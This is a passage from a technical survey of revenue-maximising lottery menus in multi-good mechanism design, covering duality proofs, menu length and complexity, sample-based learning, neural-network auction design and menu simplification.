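Raising b by any amount raises the second term by twice that amount and lowers the last by at most that amount, so the best b is 1. The total is then a + 8 − max(2a, 1), which rises until a = ½ and then falls. Its maximum is 7.5, so expected revenue is 2.5. The remaining constraints hold because A and B would lose money by buying each other's lottery or C's bundle.

| Probability that A gets good 1 | A pays | B pays | C pays | C's surplus | Average revenue |
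|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7/3 |
| ½ | 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7/3 |

Without randomness, a and b must each be 0 or 1, and the seller can earn at most 7/3. The seller can either turn A away or sell good 1 to A for 1, which forces the price of C's bundle down from 5 to 4. Selling A a half chance of good 1 for 0.5 avoids this choice. C already has a surplus of 1, because C could buy good 2 for 2. The half chance would also give C a surplus of exactly 1, so the seller can offer it to A without lowering the price of C's bundle. If the chance rises above one half, the seller loses two cents from C for every extra cent from A.

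Software that solves a linear program also returns a weight for each constraint, and these weights prove that no other solution is better. Here the constraints that stop C from imitating A and B each have a weight of ½. To see how the proof works, let A's lottery also contain good 2 with probability a′, and B's lottery good 1 with probability b′. C's utility must be at least the average of what C would get from the two lies, and C's lottery is worth at most 6, so

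p(C) ≤ 6 − ½(3a + 3a′ − p(A)) − ½(3b + 3b′ − p(B)).

Now add p(A) + p(B) to both sides and use the participation constraints p(A) ≤ a and p(B) ≤ 2b. The terms in a cancel, leaving

p(A) + p(B) + p(C) ≤ 6 + 1.5b − 1.5a′ − 1.5b′ ≤ 7.5.

Every mechanism for these three types therefore earns at most 2.5 on average, including those that the hand calculation left out.

### When there are too many types

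If a buyer's values for 30 goods are independent and each is one of two numbers, there are 2³⁰ types, just over a billion, and about 10¹⁸ incentive constraints. The seller can describe the distribution with a short list of values and probabilities for each good, but the linear program is too large to write out.

*On the Complexity of Optimal Lottery Pricing and Randomized Mechanisms* (Chen, Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2015) shows that the best menu can be long for a unit-demand buyer with independent values. The paper's example has k ordinary goods, each worth 1 or 2, and one special good, worth 0 or k + 2. Each good has its higher value with probability 1/k². For large k, every optimal menu contains at least 2^(k+1) − k − 2 different lotteries, almost as many as there are types.

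The menu is this long because of the lottery for the type with the lowest values, which gives each ordinary good with probability 1/k at a price of 1. A buyer who values m of the ordinary goods at 2 would gain m/k from this lottery, so the seller must leave that buyer at least that much utility. Suppose two buyers differ only in that the first values good i at 2 and the second values it at 1. The first usually has 1/k more utility. The second would therefore choose the first buyer's lottery unless it included at least a 1/k chance of good i, which is worth less to the second. So nearly every type needs a lottery that covers exactly the goods it values highly, and different types need different lotteries.

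Small changes to the example remove the need for lotteries. Chen and colleagues prove that item prices earn as much as any menu if each good has two possible values and all goods share the same high value, h. To see why, let xᵢ be the probability that the best menu gives good i to the type with the lowest values. Suppose that, with probability xᵢ for each i, the seller prices good i at its low value and every other good at h, and otherwise prices every good at h. This random choice earns at least as much on average as the menu, so at least one of the pricings does too. Item prices are also enough for two goods with two values each, even if the high values differ. With a third good, or a third value for each of the two goods, lotteries can earn more.

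A long menu would matter less if a computer could calculate each entry when a buyer asked for it. An efficient algorithm can do this in the example with the special good, but Chen and colleagues show that none can do it for every unit-demand buyer with independent values, even if each good has only three possible values. The proof assumes that counting the solutions to a puzzle is harder than deciding whether it has any, as nearly all complexity theorists believe. Daskalakis and co-authors had already proved a similar result for an additive buyer with two possible values per good. These results apply to exactly optimal menus, and a seller who accepts slightly less revenue can use a shorter menu.

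### Fitting a menu to a sample

A seller who doesn't know the distribution may have a sample of past buyers whose values are known. The seller can treat the sampled types as equally likely and solve the linear program for them. Dughmi and colleagues give an example in which a menu found this way is optimal for the sample but earns almost nothing from new buyers.

In their example, a unit-demand buyer values each of k goods independently, at 1 with a small probability δ, at 2 with probability δ/k, and at 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.01 and k = 10,000, a typical buyer values about 100 goods at 1. If every good costs 1, nearly everyone buys and revenue is about 1.

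The following menu does slightly better on the sample. It offers each good for 2 and, for every sampled buyer who values no good at 2, a lottery priced at 1 that picks at random among the goods that buyer values at 1. Each sampled buyer pays what their favourite good is worth to them, which is the most they would pay under any menu. Any two sampled buyers value few of the same goods, so nobody in the sample prefers a lottery meant for someone else. Average revenue on the sample is about 1.01.

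A new buyer who values no good at 2 will pay 1 for one of these lotteries only if they value all of the roughly 100 goods in it, which has a probability of about 0.01¹⁰⁰ for each lottery. So in practice only the 1% of buyers who value some good at 2 will buy anything, and revenue drops to about 0.02. The menu overfits, meaning that it is adjusted to accidental features of the data.

Dughmi and colleagues avoid overfitting to the sample by limiting the length of the menu's description. If the seller considers only menus that can be written in C bits, there are at most 2^C of them. For any single menu, average revenue on a large sample is very likely to be close to the true average. With a large enough sample, this is very likely to hold for all the menus at once, so the menu that earns the most on the sample will earn nearly as much from new buyers as the best menu of this length. To estimate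 revenue to within ε when no buyer values a good at more than H, the seller needs a number of samples proportional to C·H²/ε².

For example, a menu with ten entries for two goods takes 300 bits to describe if each probability and price takes ten bits. If prices are at most 10, a standard inequality for averages shows that a sample of about 1.1 million buyers is enough to estimate the revenue of every such menu to within 0.1, with 99% confidence. This is the worst case, and a real distribution may need far fewer buyers. The argument gives no guarantee for the overfitted menu at any sample size, because that menu gains a new entry with almost every sampled buyer, and its description grows faster than the sample.

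Limiting a menu's length makes the best menu harder to compute. A linear program cannot express a limit on the number of different lotteries, and Dughmi and colleagues prove that finding the best menu with at most C entries for a given sample is NP-hard. Guaranteeing more than about 63% of the best revenue is also NP-hard when the highest value, H, is large. Their proof uses buyers who value some goods at H and the rest at 1. If the seller chooses C goods and prices each at H, every buyer who values one of them at H pays H. The seller therefore has to choose the C goods so that as many buyers as possible value at least one of them at H, which is a well-known hard problem.

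This doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that finds a somewhat longer menu with nearly the revenue of the best C-entry menu. Such a menu would be good enough, since the seller could use a larger sample to account for the extra length. Dughmi and co-authors left open whether such an algorithm exists.

### Later learning guarantees

Balcan and Beyhaghi (2023), in *New Guarantees for Learning Revenue Maximizing Menus of Lotteries and Two-Part Tariffs*, choose a finite set of candidate menus before looking at any data, then pick the one that earns most on the sample. The candidates use only certain rounded probabilities and prices. This rounding can make a buyer switch from an expensive entry to a cheap one with almost the same utility. An adjustment by Dughmi and co-authors prevents large losses from such switches, and Balcan and Beyhaghi extend it to additive buyers and values close to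 zero.

They also study a seller who meets buyers one at a time and can change the menu after each. Even if the buyers' values follow no distribution, their algorithms guarantee that the seller's average revenue catches up over time with that of the best fixed menu in hindsight. The guarantees are stronger if the seller knows a short list of possible types. As long as every type keeps choosing the same entry, revenue is a linear function of the numbers in the menu. The seller therefore only needs to consider menus at the corners of the regions where the choices stay the same.

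*Learning to Price with Persuasion* (2026) studies a seller who also controls what the buyer learns about the good. As before, the menu that is best for the sample can lose a constant share of revenue, and discounting expensive entries more than cheap ones fixes this. *How to Sell High-Dimensional Data Optimally* (2025) studies a seller of data who knows the possible buyer types but faces too many possible states of the world to list. Its algorithm solves a linear program for a random sample of states. It needs on the order of 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best revenue, and no sample-based method can improve on this rate.

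Lotteries can also help the seller learn about a returning buyer. Zuo (2026), in *The Power of Menus in Dynamic Pricing*, considers a buyer with a fixed value v between 0 and 1 for a single good. If the buyer thinks only about the current sale, the seller can find v immediately with the earlier menu of all lotteries (q, q²/2), from which type v picks q = v. A buyer who thinks ahead would choose a smaller q to get lower prices later.

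Zuo's seller narrows down the buyer's value v by offering menus with two entries. If the seller knows that v lies between 0.6 and 0.8, the menu is {(0.8, 0.48), (1, 0.62)}. A buyer with value 0.7 is indifferent between the entries, so the choice shows whether v is above or below 0.7. The seller repeats each menu often enough that a buyer who values future gains less than present ones does not profit from a misleading choice. If the buyer's discount factor is fixed, the seller's total loss compared with charging v every time stays below a fixed limit, however many sales there are. With posted prices, the loss must grow with the number of sales, though very slowly. When a buyer refuses a posted price, the seller loses the whole sale, but a buyer who picks the cheaper entry here still gets the good 80% of the time.

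### Menus as neural networks

Another approach starts with an arbitrary menu and improves it gradually. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017) do this in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* with a neural network called RochetNet. They turned to neural networks because linear programs grow quickly, especially with several buyers. With two buyers, three goods and five possible values per good, their linear program had about 100,000 variables and four million constraints, and took 69 hours to solve.

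RochetNet takes a type v as its input and computes

u(v) = max{0, w₁·v + β₁, …, w_J·v + β_J}.

This is the indirect utility of a menu with J entries. The weights wⱼ are the probabilities in entry j, and −βⱼ is its price. A formula keeps every probability between 0 and 1. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) describes the zero in the maximum as the default option (0, 0), which is the null lottery. For any parameter values, the network represents a menu from which the buyer takes a favourite entry, so the mechanism is incentive compatible and individually rational even before training.

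Training aims to maximise the average payment, q(v)·v − u(v), over sampled types. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of types, calculates how their average payment would respond to a slight change in each number, and adjusts the numbers to raise it. This is difficult because payments jump when a buyer switches entries. In the running example, revenue rises as the seller raises the price of the bundle towards 5, then drops once C prefers a cheaper entry, and the slope just below 5 does not reflect that drop.

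Dütting and colleagues therefore smooth the buyer's choice during training. Instead of the probabilities in the favourite entry, they use a weighted average over all entries, with weights proportional to

exp(κ × the buyer's utility from the entry).

The constant κ determines how closely this follows the buyer's real choice. After the earlier 1% discount, C prefers the bundle to the next-best entry by only 0.03. The bundle gets only 42% of the weight with κ = 10, but practically all of it with κ = 1,000, the value used in the experiments. At the original prices C is indifferent, so each entry gets a third of the weight at any κ. Training therefore favours menus that leave a small gap between a buyer's best and second-best entries, as the discount does. After training, the buyer takes their favourite entry.

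The RochetNet experiments used menus with 1,000 entries, 640,000 sampled types for training and 10,000 new ones for testing. On five distributions with known optimal menus, RochetNet's revenue was within 0.05% of the optimum, and each run took less than ten minutes. For two goods with independent values uniform between 0 and 1, it earned 0.550, the same as the optimal menu to three decimal places. These tests covered simple cases, in which the best menu has only a few entries.

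The same paper introduced RegretNet, a network for several buyers that penalises profitable lies instead of ruling them out. With one buyer and the two uniform goods, RegretNet appeared to earn 0.554. No incentive compatible mechanism can earn that much, so part of this revenue came from assuming that buyers would be honest even when lying would have left them slightly better off.

### Proving that a learned menu is close to the best

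Training can stop at a menu that no small change improves, even though a different menu would earn more. To find out how much more revenue is possible, the seller needs an upper bound on what any menu could earn. Jiang, Parkes and Wang (2026), in *Duality for Optimal Multi-Item, Multi-Bidder Auction Design*, train a network to produce such bounds by setting weights on the incentive constraints, like the two weights of ½ used to prove that the running example's menu is optimal.

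The proof works only if the prices cancel, which requires the total weight on a type's own constraints to equal the type's probability plus the weight on the constraints that stop other types from imitating it. Jiang and colleagues build this rule into the network, so its weights always give a valid bound on a finite grid of types. For uniform distributions, they extend the bound to the types between the grid points. With one buyer and two goods whose values are uniformly distributed, a grid of 200 by 200 types gave an upper bound of 0.552, compared with the true optimum of 0.549. With two buyers, solving the linear program exactly was already impractical on a grid of 12 by 12.

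Such bounds are most useful with several buyers, where the best mechanism is usually unknown. *GemNet* (2024) extends RochetNet to this case by giving each buyer a menu that depends on the other buyers' reports. Two buyers may choose the same good, so the method must adjust the menus until their choices are compatible. With two buyers and two uniform goods, GemNet's auction earns 0.876. Jiang and co-authors prove that no auction in which honesty is always each buyer's best strategy can earn more than 0.892, so GemNet's is within 1.8% of the best. RegretNet's reported revenue of 0.908 is above this limit.

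Other successors change what a menu entry contains. *MenuNet* (2026) uses learned menus to match participants in markets such as those with flexible quotas, and honesty is again optimal by construction. *BundleFlow* (Wang, Jiang and Parkes, 2025) returns to a single buyer but allows goods to be worth more together than apart. A list of probabilities for separate goods is then not enough to describe a lottery. A buyer who needs both of two goods would benefit from a 50% chance of getting both, but not from a coin toss that always delivers just one, even though each good has a 50% probability in both lotteries.

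Each menu entry must specify a probability for every bundle, and 150 goods can form 2¹⁵⁰ bundles. Wang and colleagues avoid listing them by training a function that turns a few starting points into bundles, so an entry needs only the starting points, their probabilities and a price. In simulated sales of 50 to 150 goods, their menus earned between 1.11 and 2.23 times as much as simpler methods, which included the best single price for all the goods together. When they limited each entry to one bundle, with no randomness, revenue fell by up to 52.7%.

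## Several goods: when lotteries raise revenue and how long the best menu is

In *Multiproduct Haggling*, Thanassoulis (2001) considers a seller with two models of television and a buyer who wants at most one. The buyer's values for the two models are independent and uniform on [5, 6]. If both models cost p, the buyer buys nothing only when both values are below p, so revenue is p·(1 − (p − 5)²). The best p is about 5.097, which earns about 5.049.

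Suppose the seller keeps these prices and adds the lottery (½, ½) at about 5.057, which is 0.04 less. Four groups of buyers respond as follows.

| Group | Share of buyers | Payment before | Payment after | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought nothing, now take the lottery | 0.3% | 0 | 5.057 | +0.0162 |
| Bought a television, now take the lottery | 14.4% | 5.097 | 5.057 | −0.0058 |
| Still buy their preferred model | 84.6% | 5.097 | 5.097 | 0 |
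| Still buy nothing | 0.6% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Buyers whose two values differ by less than 0.08 switch to the cheaper entry. They outnumber the new customers by 45 to one, but the seller loses only 0.04 on each of them and gains more than 5 from each new customer. Revenue rises to about 5.059, a gain of 0.2%.

The same trade-off decides whether a lottery helps at other prices. With a small discount d, the new customers make up a share 2d² of all buyers and pay about p each. The buyers who switch make up a share of 4d(6 − p) and pay d less each. The net gain is therefore about

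d²·(2p − 4(6 − p)),

which is positive when p is more than twice 6 − p. Lotteries do best when the goods are worth a lot and few buyers value both of them well above the price. If the values are uniform on [0, 1], the best item price is 0.577, which is less than twice 1 − 0.577, and the lottery loses money.

Since the gain depends on d², a seller who tests a very small discount will see almost no effect. The best discount here is much larger than 0.04. In the optimal menu, each model costs about 5.216 and the lottery costs about 5.049. About 44% of buyers choose a model and 55% take the lottery. Revenue is about 5.099, or 1% more than from item prices. Thanassoulis found the form of this menu by solving linear programs on grids of types, so the evidence for its optimality is numerical.

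Adding a lottery never hurts the buyer if item prices stay the same. But the optimal menu also raises the price of choosing a model, so the average buyer loses about 0.07 compared with the best item prices, more than the 0.05 that the seller gains.

### The claim that two goods need no lotteries

In 1988 McAfee and McMillan claimed that lotteries do not help a seller with two goods and an additive buyer either, provided the density f of the buyer's values satisfies

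3f(v) + v·∇f(v) ≥ 0.

Along any ray from the origin, the density must then fall no faster than the inverse cube of the distance. Thanassoulis constructed a distribution that meets this condition but under which lotteries still increase revenue.

Nearly all buyers in this example value one good at close to 1, while their values for the other good are spread between 0 and 1. Without lotteries, the seller charges almost 1 for each good and about 1.5 for the pair. Some buyers value their favourite good slightly below its price and the other good at about ½, so they buy nothing. The seller can sell to them by offering the favourite good for certain with a half chance of the other, at slightly less than the average of the single-good price and the pair price. As in the television example, the revenue from these new customers exceeds the revenue lost from existing ones.

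The gain can be larger, and need not come from new customers. Suppose an additive buyer is equally likely to value the two goods at (1, 3) or (2, 1). Without lotteries, the seller can earn at most 3 on average, for example by charging 2 for good 1 and 4 for both goods. If the seller adds a half chance of good 2 to the first offer and raises its price to 2.5, the (2, 1) buyer still accepts it. The (1, 3) buyer would get 1 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0 from this offer, no more than from buying both goods, and so still pays 4 for both. Average revenue rises to 3.25, a gain of over 8%.

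Thanassoulis published the work on substitute goods as *Haggling over substitutes* (2004). Chawla and colleagues credit Thanassoulis and, independently, Manelli and Vincent with discovering that lotteries can raise revenue. Lahr and colleagues trace the first example to Marek Pycia's 2000 thesis.

### Proving that a menu is optimal

Lotteries don't always help with two additive goods. Manelli and Vincent showed in 2006 that if the values are independent and uniform on [0, 1], the best menu offers each good for 2/3 and the pair for (4 − √2)/3, or about 0.862.

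A proof of optimality has to rule out every other menu, including infinite ones. Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos (2014), in *Strong Duality for a Multiple-Good Monopolist*, give a general method, which works like the weights on incentive constraints in the earlier three-type proof. The method starts from the payment, v·∇u(v) − u(v), where u is the buyer's indirect utility. Integrating v₁·∂u/∂v₁ along a horizontal line gives u(1, v₂) minus the integral of u on that line. Doing the same for the other good gives

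revenue = ∫ u(1, v₂) dv₂ + ∫ u(v₁, 1) dv₁ − 3∬ u(v₁, v₂) dv₁ dv₂.

So revenue is a weighted total of the buyer's utility. The weights are positive on the right and top edges of the square, where a good has its highest value, and negative inside it.

We now match each bit of positive weight with an equal bit of negative weight at a type with lower values. Each match contributes the difference in utility between the two types. In any mechanism, utility rises by at most a dollar when one value rises by a dollar, so this contribution is at most the sum of the differences between the two types' values. Any unmatched negative weight contributes zero or less, because utility is never negative. Adding these bounds over all matches therefore gives an upper bound on the revenue of every mechanism.

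A menu that reaches such a bound is optimal. To reach it, the menu must give zero utility to types with unmatched weight, and it must give the buyer with certainty any good whose value differs between matched types.

The prices of 2/3 and 0.862 follow from these requirements. Consider buyers with a low value for good 2, who should buy only good 1. On each horizontal line, the edge has a weight of 1 and the interior has a weight of −3 per unit of length. The edge can therefore cancel a stretch of length 1/3, which runs from v₁ = 2/3 to v₁ = 1, so good 1 must cost 2/3. The whole square has positive weight 2 and negative weight 3, which leaves a weight of −1 unmatched. Buyers who get nothing must therefore fill an area of 1/3. If the pair costs P, this area is

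(2/3)² − ½(4/3 − P)² = 1/3,

which gives P = (4 − √2)/3. For buyers who take both goods, Daskalakis and colleagues match the edges with types below them and to their left.

Every optimal menu has a certificate if the density is smooth and the values are bounded. Some certificates need a step before the matching. This step splits a positive weight at one type and moves the parts in opposite directions, keeping their average position the same. Because the buyer's utility u is convex, the step never lowers the weighted total of u, so the bound remains valid. Earlier methods did not use convexity, and their bounds could be higher than any mechanism's revenue.

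The optimal menu includes a lottery when the value of good 1 is uniform on [4, 16] and the value of good 2 is independent and uniform on [4, 7]. The menu offers good 2 plus a 1/2 chance of good 1 for 8, or both goods for 12. Two ninths of buyers choose the lottery, two thirds buy both goods, and the rest buy nothing. Expected revenue is 88/9, or about 9.78.

### An optimum with infinitely many entries

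Daskalakis and colleagues also give an example with two independent values in which every optimal menu is infinite. Each value lies between 0 and 1 and has density 2(1 − x), so low values are more likely than high ones.

In the uniform case, the weights on every horizontal line cancelled at the same point, 2/3, so the border between buying good 1 and buying nothing was straight. Here the weights on the vertical line at v₁ = x cancel above the point

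v₂ = (2 − 3x)/(4 − 5x).

This point falls faster and faster as x rises, so the border between buying and not buying is a curve. A finite menu can only produce straight borders, because two entries give equal utility along a straight line.

Buyers whose value x for good 1 is below about 0.062, and whose value for good 2 is above the curve, get good 2 for certain and good 1 with probability 2/(4 − 5x)². This probability changes with x, so each x in this range has its own lottery. The menu is symmetric in the two goods and also includes the pair at a price of about 0.554.

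The infinitely many lotteries are nearly identical. The chance of getting good 1 ranges from 12.5% to about 14.7%, and the price ranges from 0.500 to 0.501. About 3% of buyers take one of these lotteries, and another 3% take one of their mirror images.

### Which mechanisms can be optimal

An extreme point is a mechanism that is not an average of two others. With one good, the extreme points are posted prices, so the seller only has to consider those. Lahr and Niemeyer show that with two or more goods, the extreme points are almost as varied as the full set of incentive compatible mechanisms.

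Suppose a finite menu is the average of two others. Within each group of buyers who choose the same entry, the buyer's payoff from the average menu has constant slopes. The payoffs from the other two menus must then have constant slopes there too, so neither menu can make buyers in the group choose different entries. With one good, the seller can still change the middle entries. In the earlier menu {(h, 2h), (1, 6 − 4h)}, buyers switch entries at values of 2 and 6 whatever h is, so the menu with h = ½ is the average of those with h = 0.4 and h = 0.6.

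With two goods, the border between buyers of (q, p) and buyers of (q′, p′) is perpendicular to q − q′, so if the border stays fixed, the direction of q − q′ does too. Where three groups of buyers meet at a point, the probability pairs in their entries are usually the corners of a triangle. Because the directions of its sides are fixed, the triangle can move, grow or shrink, but its shape cannot change. If such triangles link all the entries and enough probabilities are at 0 or 1, the menu cannot change and is an extreme point.

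An extreme point may not maximize revenue for any distribution of values. But Lahr and Niemeyer prove that, with two or more goods, every incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism can be approximated arbitrarily closely by one that is the unique revenue-maximizing mechanism for some distribution. Two mechanisms are close if they give almost the same probabilities and prices to all but a small share of types.

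An economist who sees a seller's menu but not the seller's beliefs can therefore almost never show that the seller is failing to maximise revenue. The result does not show how often the best menu is complicated, since the distributions that require complicated menus could all be unusual.

### Infinite menus for generic distributions

Lahr and colleagues proved in November 2026 that for generic distributions of an additive buyer's values for two goods, every optimal menu is infinite. They explain that the proof extends to more than two goods and to unit-demand buyers.

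A set of distributions is open if, for each distribution in it, all sufficiently similar distributions also belong to it. It is dense if every distribution has members of the set arbitrarily close to it. Lahr and colleagues call a set strongly generic if it contains a set that is both open and dense. A set is generic if it contains a dense set that is the intersection of a sequence of open sets. They show that, for every number k, the distributions for which every optimal menu has more than k entries form a strongly generic set. The distributions that require infinite menus form a generic set because they satisfy this condition for every k.

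The irrational numbers are generic among the real numbers in the same sense, even though there are rational numbers between any two of them. Similarly, there are distributions with finitely many types arbitrarily close to every distribution, and these always have a finite optimal menu. A generic set also need not have probability one, since a generic set of numbers can have total length zero.

The proof starts from any finite optimal menu, such as Manelli and Vincent's for uniform values, and constructs a slightly different distribution for which a longer menu earns more.

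Suppose the seller adds a 50% chance of getting the pair, at slightly less than half the pair's price. The buyers who take it lie in a narrow strip around the border between buying the pair and buying nothing. About half of them would otherwise have paid the full price and the rest nothing, so the revenue gains and losses nearly cancel. If the strip's width is proportional to a small number ε, the net loss is proportional to ε².

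With two goods, the seller can replace this lottery with a continuous range of similar ones, some with a slightly higher chance of good 1 and others with a slightly higher chance of good 2. Buyers choose among them according to how much they prefer one good to the other. The loss is still proportional to ε², but the strip now has curved edges.

Lahr and colleagues then change the distribution by moving a few buyers from just below each curved edge to just above it. Those who cross the lower edge now pay about half the price of the pair instead of nothing, and those who cross the upper edge pay the full price instead of half. Enough buyers move to raise revenue by an amount proportional to ε^(7/4), which exceeds the loss when ε is small. If ε = 0.0001, for example, ε^(7/4) is ten times ε².

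A menu with at most k entries gains much less from this change. Its borders are straight and limited in number, so they can follow the curved edges only for short stretches. Elsewhere, the buyers who moved pay the same as before. For small enough ε, the infinite menu therefore earns more than any menu with k entries. This means no menu with k entries is optimal, even if the infinite menu isn't optimal either.

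This proves that the set is dense. It is also open because the best revenue from all menus and the best revenue from menus with k entries both change continuously with the distribution, so any gap between them remains after a small enough change in the distribution.

The theorem does not cover independent values, because its proof moves buyers across the curved edges, which generally makes initially independent values dependent. Lahr and colleagues expect that a modified proof would work, but they have not given one. The example with densities 2(1 − x) shows that independent values can require an infinite menu, but not that they usually do.

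The theorem shows that every finite menu earns less than the best menu, but it gives no lower bound on the difference, which may be tiny.

### When each entry has a cost

A real seller has to design, price and advertise each entry. Lahr and colleagues therefore suppose that a menu with k entries, including the null lottery, costs the seller λC(k), where C rises without limit as k grows and the positive number λ sets the scale of the cost. The best menu is then finite. As λ falls toward zero, the best menu never gets shorter, and for generic distributions its length grows without bound.

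A lower cost per menu entry can leave buyers worse off. In one of their examples, 70% of buyers value the two goods at (4/5, 1/5), the other 30% value them at (1, 1), and each paid entry costs the seller λ. If λ is between 1/10 and 1, the seller offers only the pair, at a price of 1, and everyone buys it. If λ is below 1/10, the seller also offers good 1 alone for 4/5 and raises the price of the pair to 9/5. Revenue before costs rises from 1 to 1.1, but average buyer surplus falls from 0.3 to 0.06 because the second group pays more. The first group has no surplus under either menu, but it no longer gets good 2, so the total surplus of buyers and seller before costs falls from 1.3 to 1.16.

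Reading a long menu may also be costly for the buyer. The best menu again grows without bound as this cost vanishes, but a higher cost can sometimes lengthen it. Suppose 10% of buyers value the two goods at (1, 0), 20% at (0, ½) and 70% at (⅛, ⅛), and that reading a menu costs the buyer λ for each paid entry. If λ is below ⅛, the seller offers the pair for ¼ − λ and serves everyone. If λ is slightly above ⅛, compensating the third group for reading the menu is no longer worthwhile, so the seller offers the goods separately to the other two groups, for 1 − 2λ and ½ − 2λ. The menu then has two paid entries instead of one.

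Lahr and colleagues point to Amazon's cloud service EC2, which had one type of virtual machine in 2006 and now lists more than 1,300 in one region. The growth fits their prediction, but customers also need different amounts of memory and processing power, so price discrimination may explain only part of it.

### When a short menu is exactly optimal

Many of the distributions economists use in examples have short optimal menus. Daskalakis and colleagues show that when two goods have independent exponential values, the optimal menu has at most two paid entries. For example, if the average values are 1 and 2, the buyer can pay 2 for the first good and a 50% chance of the second, or pay a higher price for both. If the averages are equal, the seller offers the goods only as a pair.

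Daskalakis, Deckelbaum and Tzamos also give an exact test for whether selling only the full bundle is optimal, and apply it to n goods with independent values uniform on [c, c + 1]. For any n, selling only the bundle is optimal if c is large enough. Pavlov had shown earlier that with two goods, a c of about 0.077 is enough. But for any fixed c, selling only the bundle stops being optimal once there are enough goods. When c = 1, so that values lie between 1 and 2, their calculation shows that it is not optimal for four or more goods.

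With many goods, selling only the full bundle loses some revenue, because a good price for the bundle turns away some buyers who value one good at its maximum, c + 1, and the others near their minimum. The seller can offer these buyers their favourite good alone at slightly less than c + 1. Few buyers of the full bundle would switch, because most of them gain more from the bundle. If the seller instead cut the bundle's price enough to keep these buyers, almost everyone would buy, and raising the price again would be profitable. The loss from selling only the bundle is still small when n is large, because its revenue approaches the total value of the goods.

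When goods are complements, whether bundling is optimal also depends on the buyers who value some good at its maximum. Zhong supposes that owning all the goods together multiplies their total value by a premium α. If the bundle's value satisfies a standard regularity condition and all of these buyers gain from buying the bundle, selling only the bundle is uniquely optimal for every sufficiently high α. If any of them does not gain, selling only the bundle is suboptimal at every α.

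With two goods whose values are uniform on [0, 1], the best bundle price is about 0.816α. A buyer with values (1, 0) values the bundle at α, so she gains from buying it. With three such goods, the best price is above α, so a buyer with values (1, 0, 0) does not buy the bundle. Selling only the bundle is therefore not optimal, however large the premium.

Zhong finds similar thresholds when a seller offers a core product with optional add-ons, as software firms do. Chen and Gui (2026) characterise the best menu for two goods under the same kind of premium when the density is symmetric.

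Other recent results assume that a single number determines all of a buyer's values. As Zhong describes them, Yang (2025) studies when the best menu is nested, with a basic bundle and successive upgrades. Feng (2025) gives conditions for menus in which several upgrade paths branch from one basic bundle. Kwak (2026) obtains a nested menu from an ordering of types and shows that with additive values this menu is equivalent to selling the goods separately.

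Lahr and colleagues argue that, within their model, any condition that guarantees a short menu must be special, because small changes to the distribution can break it. But this depends on which changes count as small. In their proof, with ε = 0.0001, the density changes by at most 0.01 at any point, but the changes occur in strips so narrow that its slope can change by something on the order of 1,000. The tests of Daskalakis and colleagues depend on the density's slope as well as its height. Lahr and colleagues leave open whether infinite menus are still generic when two densities count as close only if their slopes are close too.

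## Shortening a menu at a known cost in revenue

A seller whose best menu is infinite, or too long to post, can keep the few entries that earn most or round similar entries to the same lottery. Either way, the seller can work out in advance how much revenue this might lose.

### Keeping the entries that earn most

Suppose a menu has M entries, and a share sⱼ of buyers choose entry j at price pⱼ. Entry j earns sⱼpⱼ, and these amounts add up to the menu's revenue. If the seller deletes other entries, everyone who chose entry j still likes it best, so it still earns at least sⱼpⱼ. Buyers whose entry was deleted either choose another or leave, and neither reduces what the remaining entries earn. A seller who keeps the m entries that earn the most therefore keeps at least a fraction m/M of the revenue.

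Keeping only one entry of the best m-entry menu gives an inequality that Hart and Nisan use throughout their 2018 paper:

best revenue from m entries ≤ m × best revenue from one entry.

For an additive buyer, the best single entry is the bundle of all the goods. Anyone who would pay p for a lottery would also pay p for the whole bundle, so the seller can replace the lottery with the bundle without losing a sale.

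In the running example with types A, B and C, the three menu entries earn 1/6, 2/3 and 5/3, for a total revenue of 2.5. If the seller keeps only the bundle at a price of 5, it preserves two thirds of that revenue, twice the guaranteed third. The seller can then raise the bundle's price to 6 and earn 2.

No factor smaller than m works in general. Suppose a buyer values good 1 at 1 and good 2 at 0 with probability 10/11, and values good 1 at 0 and good 2 at 10 with probability 1/11. The bundle earns 1 at a price of 1 and 10/11 at a price of 10, so a single entry earns at most 1. If the seller instead prices good 1 at 1 and good 2 at 10, each good earns 10/11, for a total of 20/11, or about 1.82. If H replaces 10 and the probabilities become H/(H + 1) and 1/(H + 1), the two prices earn 2H/(H + 1), which approaches 2 as H grows. Hart and Nisan extend the example to k goods, where k prices earn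 almost k times as much as the bundle.

Longer menus can keep raising revenue even with two goods. Hart and Nisan prove that a menu of m entries can earn at least c·m^(1/7) times as much as the best single entry, where c is a positive constant, and they doubt that 1/7 is the best possible exponent. They also construct a distribution of two correlated, unbounded values for which the best single entry earns a finite amount but revenue grows without limit as the menu gets longer. By the inequality, any menu of m entries also earns a finite amount there, so no fixed menu length guarantees a positive share of the best revenue for all distributions.

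### Rounding the probabilities and discounting the prices

If values are bounded, the seller can shorten a menu of any length by rounding. For an additive buyer whose values for k goods all lie between 0 and 1, the seller rounds every probability up to the next multiple of 1/n and multiplies every price by 1 − ε. Each of the k probabilities rises by less than 1/n, so no type's value for an entry rises by more than δ = k/n.

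Suppose type v chose an entry at price p on the original menu and chooses the rounded version of an entry that originally cost p′ on the new one. With a discount alone, the earlier argument gave ε(p − p′) ≤ 0. Rounding can raise v's value for one entry by up to δ more than for another, so the bound becomes ε(p − p′) ≤ δ. Therefore p′ ≥ p − δ/ε, and the buyer pays at least (1 − ε)(p − δ/ε). If one entry costs δ/ε more than another, its discount is larger by δ, enough to offset any rounding error.

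With δ = ε², the entry the buyer now chooses had an original price at most ε below that of the buyer's original choice, so revenue is at least (1 − ε)(R − ε), where R is the original revenue. Each probability now has n + 1 possible values, so the menu contains at most (n + 1)^k − 1 different lotteries besides the null lottery. When several entries round to the same lottery, the seller keeps the cheapest. If none is cheapest, which can happen when there are infinitely many, the seller charges the infimum of their prices.

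For two goods and ε = 0.1, δ is 0.01 and n is 200. The menu then has at most 201² − 1 = 40,400 entries and earns at least 0.9(R − 0.1). With three goods, the limit is about 27 million entries.

These are worst-case figures. For two goods with independent uniform values, the best revenue is 0.549 and the guarantee is only 0.404, but a single price of 0.816 for the pair earns 0.544.

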